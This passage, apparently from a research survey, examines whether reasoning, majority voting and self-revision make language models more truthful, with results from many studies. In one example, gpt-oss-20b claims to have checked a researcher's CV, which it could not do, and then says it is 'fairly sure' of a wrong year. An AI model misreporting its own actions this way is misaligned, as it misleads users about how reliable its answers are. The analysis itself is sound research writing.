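A model can also invent facts as it reasons. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts extracted from all 100 traces per question. They inspected 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, although 20 is too few to rule out an error rate of 10 percent. They set aside traces that had no facts or whose facts the checker could not determine to be true or false. They called the rest clean if every fact was true and hallucinated if at least one was false.

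On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of reasoning traces without false facts led to correct answers, compared with 26.4 percent of traces with false facts. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. These gaps overstate how much false facts in the reasoning reduce accuracy, because hard questions tend to lead to both false facts and wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time, whether or not its trace contains a false fact. Suppose also that 90 of 100 traces for the easy question contain no false facts, compared with 10 of 100 for the hard one. When the two questions are pooled, 82 percent of traces without false facts lead to correct answers but only 18 percent of traces with them do, even though the false facts have no effect on the answers.

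The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces within each question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the accuracy of the hallucinated traces against that of the clean traces and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. Equal accuracy would give a slope of one, so they interpret the lower slopes as a systematic loss of accuracy. But the slopes alone are weak evidence, because accuracy measured on as few as ten traces is noisy, and noise in the clean-trace figures flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect.

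A simulation of choosing among traces gives better evidence, because it also holds the question fixed:

| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only traces that contain facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Only traces whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Excluding traces with false facts added 1.1 points on SimpleQA Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. The full difference between clean and hallucinated traces must be larger, since the middle row includes both kinds of trace, but question difficulty probably explains much of the pooled gaps of 15 and 39 points. It is also unclear whether a false fact leads the model to a wrong answer, or the model reaches a wrong answer first and then generates false facts to support it.

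The last row depends on web search, which is outside information. A system that can look up every intermediate fact could usually look up the answer instead. Without search, preferring traces that contain facts gains 2.3 points on SimpleQA Verified and 1.5 on EntityQuestions. The simulation also left out 25 and 39 questions, respectively, because they had no traces of one of the required kinds, though a working system would still have to respond to them.

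### Why higher pass@k is not yet higher truthfulness

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct, but a user normally sees only one, so a model with a high pass@100 can still be wrong most of the time.

Guessing can raise pass@k too. A model that picks at random from 20 plausible years will find the right one within 100 attempts more than 99 percent of the time, so a high pass@100 on a question like the one about Pennington requires little knowledge. Guessing helps less on the EntityQuestions items, because Gekhman and colleagues chose kinds of facts with many possible answers.

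Nor does pass@k distinguish a false answer from an admission of ignorance. Zhao and colleagues counted these separately on SimpleQA, telling the models below to answer only when sure. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were correct, calculated from their figures:

| Model | Reasoning | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct when attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 20.1 | 24.5 | 45 |
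| GPT-5 | on | 41.4 | 14.9 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 22.4 | 48.1 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | on | 3.3 | 30.0 | 10 |

With reasoning, GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the filler and priming experiments, gained almost 10 points in correct answers but 19 in wrong ones. It attempted more questions, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable than before. Qwen3 8B gave far fewer wrong answers but no more correct ones. Gemini had a budget of only 256 reasoning tokens, which often cut its reasoning short, so a larger budget might change its balance of correct and wrong answers.

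### Longer reasoning and confident errors

Turning reasoning on often helps, but making it longer adds much less. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in 14 models on three sets of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning increased the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 percent of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer with shorter reasoning. Two of the 14 models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, made fewer false statements with longer reasoning, but mostly because they declined more questions.

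Models from late 2026 recall much more, but switching between the highest effort settings still makes little difference. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law and health, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 percent of questions correctly at "xhigh" effort and 68 percent at "max". On an earlier version, *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra had a net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, of 44 at "high" effort and 43 at "xhigh". These comparisons cover only the top effort settings, so they do not show how much reasoning helps compared with no reasoning.

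The traces suggest one way longer reasoning produces errors. In one example, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low reasoning effort. At high effort, it wrote that a researcher had received recognition from AAAI, an AI society, "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned checking his CV, which it could not do, and eventually wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this pattern to confirmation bias, in which people look for support for what they already believe.

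Their statistical evidence for the pattern is less convincing. On SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7 percent of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2 percent of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so measured in tokens, the wrong answer would typically have appeared later at high effort.

Reasoning can also make a model miss questions that it gets right without reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA with and without reasoning. Reasoning corrected wrong answers on 11.74 percent of the questions and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 7.50 percent, a net gain of about four points. For example, the model correctly answered without reasoning that Australia administers Christmas Island. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Some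 of these changes are probably random, since the model sampled its answers and two runs in the same mode would also differ. Random changes should roughly cancel out in the net gain, but they inflate both percentages.

A perfect rule for choosing between reasoning first and answering directly would have reached 63.9 percent accuracy, compared with 56.4 percent for always reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to make this choice from the question, but it reached only 54.9 percent. The method they propose does better. It retrains the model by rewarding its reasoning relative to its direct answers.

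Stated confidence can also rise with reasoning. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on predicting how confident experts were in statements from the UN climate panel. As the reasoning budget rose from zero to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6 to 21.3 percent. This test measures agreement with expert judgements rather than recall of facts. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports results consistent with confidence outpacing accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, but its evidence for a larger Llama model is incomplete.

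Several other studies compare models trained to reason with models without that training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that 38.3 percent of the claims in long answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B were correct, against 51.4 percent for its non-reasoning counterpart. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports higher error rates for reasoning models on three other tests, including TruthfulQA. Because the models in each pair have different weights, the extra training, rather than the written reasoning, could explain the lower accuracy. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) attributes part of the conflict between studies to differences in that training.

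*PhantomBench* (2026) also found more hallucination in reasoning models, but a larger reasoning budget did not increase the rate. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was lower at medium effort than at low effort, which seems to conflict with the 25-point increase on SimpleQA. However, the two tests used different questions, and many of the model's traces ran past the token limit at medium and high effort.

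### Training a model to reason for recall

A model that learned its usual way of reasoning from math and code may not be using the best way to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already reasoned by default. This raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On MATH, it slightly lowered accuracy for three models but raised it for GPT-5.2. The effect is small, and a prompt evidently leaves most of the remaining errors uncorrected.

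They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers without grading the reasoning. This changes the weights, so it isn't an inference-time method, but it indicates how much better a model might become at using reasoning to recall facts. Exact matches with the reference answers rose from 36.5 to 63.6 percent on TriviaQA. Much of this gain came from a change in how the model wrote its answers. Under a looser measure that first extracts the answer from the reply, the gain was 9.9 points on TriviaQA, 4.2 on Natural Questions and 0.6 on SimpleQA, where the trained model scored only 4.1 percent.

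The average trace grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the reasoning did not look consistently better. When training corrected a wrong answer, the model often just named the right answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the text that best helps a model recall a fact need not make sense to a human reader as an argument.

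## Sampling many answers and taking a vote

Taking a vote is the simplest way to get a single answer from many samples without outside help. The model answers the same question many times, and a program returns the most common answer.

### How self-consistency works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard version. The prompt contains a few worked examples, so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The decoder samples m complete responses at a temperature above zero. A program then extracts the final answer from each response, ignores the reasoning, and returns the answer a that maximises

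Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

where aᵢ is the final answer in response i, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. In one example, a woman sells her nine leftover eggs for $2 each. Two of three responses reach $18 by different routes, the third makes a mistake and gets another number, and the vote returns $18.

Voting should help because a hard problem usually has several correct lines of reasoning that reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the scores of PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, on every test below, compared with a single greedy response that included reasoning.

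| Test | Greedy (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes-no questions that combine facts) | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 79.0 | 80.7 |

The method uses no labels beyond the worked examples, no extra training and no second model. It does need answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters, and a model that is right at least some of the time. UL2, a much smaller model, scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

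Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each response by the probability PaLM assigned to it. On GSM8K, this scored 74.1 percent, no better than counting every response equally. Once adjusted for length, PaLM's probabilities were similar for right and wrong responses, so the weights gave little information about which responses were right.

Voting helps much less when the model has to recall a single fact. In the *Inside-Out* experiment, the most frequent answer among 1,000 samples was right barely more often than the greedy answer. The samples contained no written reasoning, so separate lines of reasoning could not converge on the answer.

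### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that an odd number n of voters each answer a yes-no question, independently of one another, and that each is right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. As n grows, this probability approaches one if p is above a half and zero if p is below a half. The earlier figures for a majority of 25 draws come from this formula.

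The theorem applies to one question at a time, so p is not the model's score on a whole test. Repeated samples on one question are independent, because each has its own random draws, and they all come from the same distribution over answers. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, summed over all the reasoning that could lead to it. The vote therefore converges on the model's most probable answer to that question, whether or not it is true.

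Two invented sets of yes-no questions show how much this matters. On 60 percent of the questions in set A, the model has a 0.8 chance of being right, and on the other 40 percent it has a 0.3 chance. On 90 percent of the questions in set B, it has a 0.65 chance, and on the other 10 percent it has a 0.15 chance. With one sample per question, its expected accuracy is 60 percent on both sets.

| Votes per question | Set A (%) | Set B (%) |
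|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 63 | 69 |
| 25 | 61 | 85 |
| No limit | 60 | 90 |

As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the more probable one, which is 60 percent in set A and 90 percent in set B. Accuracy on set A rises at first because a few votes are enough to get the easy questions right. It then falls because further votes remove the model's remaining chance of getting the hard ones right by luck. We can't predict which of these patterns to expect from a benchmark that reports only single-sample accuracy.

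Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether stable preferences of this kind account for the agreement when a vote is wrong. For each question, they used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it chose each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies and compared the agreement with that in a held-out run. For five open models on two benchmarks, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement. It reproduced less for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, especially on competition math. But the GPT-4.1 data came from many people who wrote their own prompts, and a model's preferences can change with the prompt.

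### Votes that hurt

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 of the hardest GPQA questions, each with four options. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models and compared the accuracy of a single sample with the accuracy of a vote. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama 3 8B. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama.

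The average can still rise because the gains can be larger than the losses. Voting hurts accuracy on a question only when a wrong answer is more popular than the right one. The right answer then has less than half the probability, so accuracy can fall by at most 50 points. If the right answer is the most popular of four options, it may have only a little over a quarter of the probability, so accuracy can rise by almost 75 points. The largest losses in the study were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

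The headline percentages make voting look worse than it is because they count every drop in accuracy, however small. If a model gets a question right once in 50 tries, the vote removes that chance and lowers its accuracy on the question by two percentage points, which counts as much as a drop of 47 points. Still, when the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, the user is better off without the vote.

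One remedy is to vote only where it helps. Bahuguna calculated that using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would add roughly 10 to 14 points over a single sample. A rule that doesn't need the key first drew eight samples, returned their most frequent answer if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise took the full vote of 64. It scored about the same as always taking the full vote, with around a third fewer samples. Among the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's vote was right 52.5 percent of the time and Llama's only 28.6 percent. These 7- and 8-billion-parameter models had no special training to reason and were answering questions far above their level, so the percentages are weak evidence about stronger models.

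### How many independent votes are 25 samples worth?

A common correction for votes that tend to be wrong together replaces n with an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between whether one vote is right and whether another is. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, credits the use of ρ for repeated samples to Bay and Yearick, who extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated sampling. If ρ = 0, 25 votes count as 25 independent votes, but they count as about seven if ρ = 0.1 and about two if ρ = 0.5. If ρ is above 0, the effective number of votes can't exceed 1/ρ, however many samples one draws.

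The formula comes from the variance of an average, and it assumes that all the votes are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. If each vote has variance σ², the average of n votes has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as the average of n_eff independent votes. The formula describes how much the share of right votes varies, not how often the majority is right.

Samples on a single question are still independent. The correlation appears when questions are pooled, because one correct sample suggests that the question is easy and that other samples will be correct too. In the invented sets above, ρ is 0.25 for set A and 0.094 for set B, so 25 samples are worth 3.6 and 7.7 independent votes. With those numbers and p = 0.6, Condorcet's theorem would predict about 65 to 68 percent for set A and 71 to 73 percent for set B. The true figures are 61 and 85 percent. The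 formula correctly gives set B the larger benefit, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of the benefit, which depends on how many questions the model gets right more than half the time and how many less.

Shu found that voting did not help in one mathematics test. On 190 of the harder MATH problems, a single sample from GPT-4o mini was right 64.1 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 17 samples was right 63.9 percent. Errors within groups of seven samples had a correlation of 0.66, and at that level 17 votes are worth about one and a half independent votes. But the main analysis marks each sample right or wrong and counts a vote as correct only if more than half the samples are right. An ordinary vote picks the most common answer, which can be correct without a majority, so this measure may understate the benefit of voting.

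### Polling models on yes-no questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues set out to test whether voting makes models more truthful when nothing can check the answers. They used five open models: Gemma 3 4B, two sizes of gpt-oss and two of Qwen3. The yes-no questions came from four sources:

- Humanity's Last Exam (35 questions)
- BoolQ, which consists of everyday factual questions (100)
- Com2Sense, which asks whether a short scenario makes sense (100)
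- Predict-the-Future, about events after the models' training ended (100)

For each question, the researchers drew 25 samples at each of two temperatures and compared five rules for choosing an answer, including a plain majority vote. Another rule picked the answer with the highest stated confidence, and a third weighted each vote by its stated confidence. A fourth weighted votes by how popular the model predicted each answer would be.

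The fifth, the Surprisingly Popular rule, also uses predictions about other voters. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed it in 2017 for human crowds in which only a minority knows the answer. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Eighty percent say yes and expect 95 percent to agree. The other 20 percent correctly say no but expect 80 percent to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 percent. Only 80 percent said yes, so "no" was more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it.

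None of the rules gave a consistent improvement. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3 235B, at temperature 1:

| Questions | Average single sample (%) | Majority of 25 (%) | Surprisingly Popular (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| BoolQ | 69.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 |
| Com2Sense | 75.6 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Predict-the-Future | 51.8 | 52.1 | 52.0 |

There were exceptions, such as BoolQ, where majority voting raised the smaller gpt-oss model's score from 74.0 to 79.9 percent. But with 100 questions, the margin of error on a score is around 8 to 10 points either way, so a modest gain could be due to chance, and the study could just as easily have missed a real one.

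The Surprisingly Popular rule needs some voters who know the answer and also know that most others don't. Repeated samples from one model are a poor substitute for such voters because they all come from the same weights. The paper describes large gains from the rule on Humanity's Last Exam, but for single models at temperature 1, the changes there range from a loss of about five points to a gain of four. The test has 35 questions, so each is worth almost three points.

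For three of the four models tested on Com2Sense, majority voting appears to cut accuracy by more than 20 points, for example from 62.5 to 38.9 percent for the smaller gpt-oss. Voting would cause a fall that large only if the right answer narrowly lost on many questions. Such close votes should often change with new samples, yet the most frequent answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5 percent of cases. Something other than voting, such as how the program read the replies, probably explains much of the drop.

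Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure to correlated errors. To test whether the correlation depends on the subject matter, they gave models random strings and asked for pseudo-random outputs. Different models still tended to make the same choices, even though there was no correct answer. They conclude that the models share biases unrelated to knowledge. The control shows that such biases exist, but it doesn't measure how many factual errors they cause and how many come from misconceptions the models learned from similar training text.

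The format also made voting unlikely to help. A yes-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong votes cannot be split among several answers, and the right answer wins only if it has more than half the probability. The prompts also called for only a "yes" or "no", whereas self-consistency relies on different lines of written reasoning reaching the same answer. The StrategyQA result suggests that reasoning matters more here than the number of options, because those are yes-no questions too and voting over reasoned answers added six points.

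### Why voting works in mathematics

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that extra samples help in mathematics and programming because a verifier can pick out the correct ones. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of their paper published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, also contrasts truthfulness with problems whose answers can be checked.

A plain vote never checks an answer, so a verifier doesn't explain why voting works, though it does explain how a system can turn a high pass@k into right answers. Voting alone raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 18 points. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) lets us separate the contributions of voting and verification. It tested three open reasoning models on 150 problems from recent math competitions, with 16 samples per problem. The vote was right 78.4 percent of the time without a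 verifier. At least one sample was right 87.7 percent of the time, so a perfect verifier could have added about nine points.

Scattered errors are a better explanation. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem. If its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong numbers, each has a probability of 7 percent and the right answer easily wins the vote. If one wrong number has a probability of 40 percent, the right answer loses. Wrong numerical answers can differ from one another, but a yes-no question has only one wrong answer. This explanation also predicts that voting should fail on a math problem with one common mistake, even though a verifier is as available for that problem as for the others.

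More votes from the same model do little to fix such problems. Ma and Zhang drew eight further responses and replaced the original answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. When they required seven or eight to agree, they never replaced an answer. They also had the models write programs, which they then ran. Replacing an answer only when at least six of eight programs agreed on a new one corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. But a tool does the calculation when code is run, so the gain does not come from the model alone.

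### Reasoning makes errors coincide

If scattered errors make voting work, one can measure the scatter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here, n is the number of wrong samples on the problem and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "12" and two of them "15", then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. C is zero if all six differ and one if all six are the same.

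Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, with written reasoning on and off. Each model's weights were the same in both settings. The table gives the average collision index. AIME and AMC are math competitions, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question.

| Test | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
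| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the two averages cover different problems, and the problems they still got wrong might have more tempting mistakes. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Nine comparisons had enough such problems, and in all nine, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on. The ten comparisons cover only two models from one family, which limits how broadly the result applies.

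The table also supports the idea that errors scatter more in mathematics, and the number of options explains only part of the difference. A model that spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong options in MMLU-Pro would have a collision index of about 0.11. The actual figures are 0.59 to 0.77, so the models' errors are heavily concentrated on particular wrong options.

Across eight models on MATH-500, voting removed the same share of errors whether or not the models reasoned. A vote of eight added 1.1 points for models that reasoned and 3.5 points for those that did not, but the reasoning models had less room to improve because they were already right about 95 percent of the time. Dividing each gain by the error rate with one answer, (accuracy with eight votes − accuracy with one) / (1 − accuracy with one), gives 25 percent for both groups. Reasoning makes the remaining errors harder to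 outvote, but it also leaves fewer problems on which the model is usually wrong. In the ten comparisons with fixed weights, reasoning lowered the share of problems with fewer than half the samples right from 37 to 14 percent on average.

Althoubi also tested whether weighting votes by the model's confidence improved the result, using signals such as token probabilities, response length and a probe. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test did significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote returned the same answer as the plain one 98.5 percent of the time, much as Wang and colleagues had found with PaLM.

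### Agreement as a signal

People often use the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models to questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course had collected the answers, with 50 samples per question. Accuracy tended to rise with agreement, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and test.

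The largest model's samples agreed with each other most, but its voted answers were not more accurate. On GPQA, an average of 89 percent of GPT-4.1's samples gave the most frequent answer, compared with 82 percent for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but that answer was correct slightly less often (48 against 52 percent). When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini, asking the model to reason first reduced this error rate from 39 to 28 percent.

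Some of this agreement may come from a preference for an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's vote fell from 50 to 29 percent, though with so few questions the margins of error overlap. A vote can't remove a preference for a position, because the options appear in the same order for every sample.

Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the same data, stopping once a consensus had formed used an average of 20 samples instead of 50, with no increase in wrong votes. One would expect this if the samples only reveal the model's most probable answer, which is often clear early on. Some wrong answers appear in every sample, so neither more votes nor detectors based on disagreement will find them.

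### Votes across several models

Polling different models might avoid errors that one model keeps repeating. It also adds information from other models, so a gain would not show that any one model had become more truthful on its own.

The evidence is mixed. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5 percent, and three other models also beat the vote. But the average model scored about 75 percent, so the vote is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

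The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If this includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, the real overlap is smaller. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but if all 15 had guessed at random among the four options, at least one would have been right on about 98.7 percent. The result therefore does not support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

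*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports better results. Qwen3 235B produced 12 candidate answers to each question. One method chose among them by Qwen's own vote. The other used the consensus of a panel of Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, each of which had solved the problem separately. The last column shows the share of questions for which at least one of the candidates was right.

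| Test | Qwen's own vote (%) | Panel's choice (%) | Best possible choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (math) | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

The 20-point gain on AIME is the most striking, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to six problems. The difference on GPQA was small enough to be due to chance. Voting with Qwen3 235B also scored lower on GPQA than voting with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Bahuguna's study, which is surprising for a model more than 30 times larger. If something in the test setup, such as a limit on response length, lowered Qwen3 235B's scores, part of the panel's gain may have come from avoiding that problem.

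Liu attributes the improvement to less correlated errors. The average correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between families. On AIME 2024, a panel of different models also beat repeated samples of one equally accurate model by 12.5 to 16.7 points, which suggests that the extra accuracy did not come only from adding stronger models. But the correlation between families is still high enough that, by the formula above, an unlimited number of votes would be worth only about two independent ones.

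The kind of error matters as well. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems and 0.4 percent of MATH-500, but on 3 percent of GPQA and 14 percent of MMLU-Pro. Shared errors also occurred in mathematics, at 4 percent on OlympiadBench. Liu describes some of the GPQA cases as shared conventions, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. Ding found a similar overlap between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of the GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as their general preferences among the options would predict.

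These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different baselines. Liu compares the panel with repeated samples of one member, while Manrique and colleagues compare it with the best member. Liu acknowledges that a simple vote of the panel doesn't beat its best member when the models differ greatly in strength. Ma and Zhang found that a stronger model could correct a weaker model's vote on competition math, but that the combination was likewise not clearly better than the stronger model alone.

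Labelled examples can show which models to trust. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) collected probability estimates from 15 models on 254 questions from a prediction market. Douven trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to combine the estimates, using 160 questions with known outcomes. On 94 later questions, both were more accurate than every individual model and every simple average. The regression did about as well as the network, so most of the benefit came from learning how much weight to give each model, which required the outcomes of past questions.

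## Asking the model to check and revise its own answer

Another approach is to show the model its own answer, ask what is wrong with it, and have it write a better one. This asks the model to examine an answer, whereas voting only counts them. When a model revises its answer without outside feedback, such as tools, search or labels, researchers call it intrinsic self-correction.

### Drafting, criticising and rewriting

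In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it using the criticism, with a separate prompt for each step. The model repeats the criticism and rewriting for up to four rounds, or until a stopping condition is met. Each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. In one example, the first draft of a program added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model recommended the formula N(N + 1)/2 in its criticism and used it in the second draft.

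The method worked well on tasks where quality was a matter of taste or of following instructions. In comparisons of dialogue responses, GPT-4's revised version beat its first draft about 75 percent of the time. (The choice of judge matters in such comparisons, and one self-critique result covered later reverses when the judge changes.) But on school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. ChatGPT's criticism of its math solutions was "everything looks good" 94 percent of the time, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong.

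One possible reason is that a model tends to repeat its draft when the draft is in its input. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a four-step method meant to prevent this. If a user asks for politicians born in New York City, the model first drafts a list, which might wrongly include Michael Bloomberg, who was born in Boston. It then plans questions to check the draft, such as where Bloomberg was born, answers them separately, and writes a new list using those answers. In the "factored" version, the draft is left out of the input while the model answers the check questions, so it can't bias the answer towards New York. This version did better than one that produced all the steps in a single pass.

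The method suits lists because a list can be split into claims, and checking each claim is easier than producing the whole list. An answer that is a single date can't be split this way.

### When revision raises accuracy

Whether revision helps depends on how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right answers it spoils. Let a be the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and r the share of right answers that it ruins. The new accuracy is

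a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than a only if

c/r > a/(1 − a)

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, revision raises its accuracy only if it is more than four times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Suppose revision fixes 15 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of the right ones, which makes it only three times as likely. It fixes 3 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy falls to 79 percent.

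If a model is already 95 percent accurate, revision improves its accuracy only when the share of errors it fixes is more than 19 times the share of right answers it spoils. A model that still fixed 15 percent of its errors would have to spoil less than about 0.8 percent of its right answers. A stronger model therefore needs more accurate checking to keep revision from lowering its accuracy, and its remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

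Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, states the same formula in terms of the change in accuracy and measured both rates in open models. In three of the cases, the rates were as follows:

| Model and test | Accuracy before (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | c/r | a/(1 − a) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 43.0 |
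| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 88.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 87.6 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one also changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose 25 points because it had few right answers to begin with. The larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers, yet its score fell by a point. But the smaller model's starting score is so low for school math that its first prompt may have left it little room to reason. If so, much of its gain came from solving the problems properly for the first time rather than from finding mistakes.

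Across 29 models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Zhang also tried five revision instructions on 11 models, using the same first answers each time. All five lowered average accuracy on BoolQ, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. Some models instead keep wrong answers. Given the choice to KEEP or CHANGE each of its GSM8K answers, Olmo 3 7B never changed one, although about 60 percent were wrong.

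### Repeating the revision

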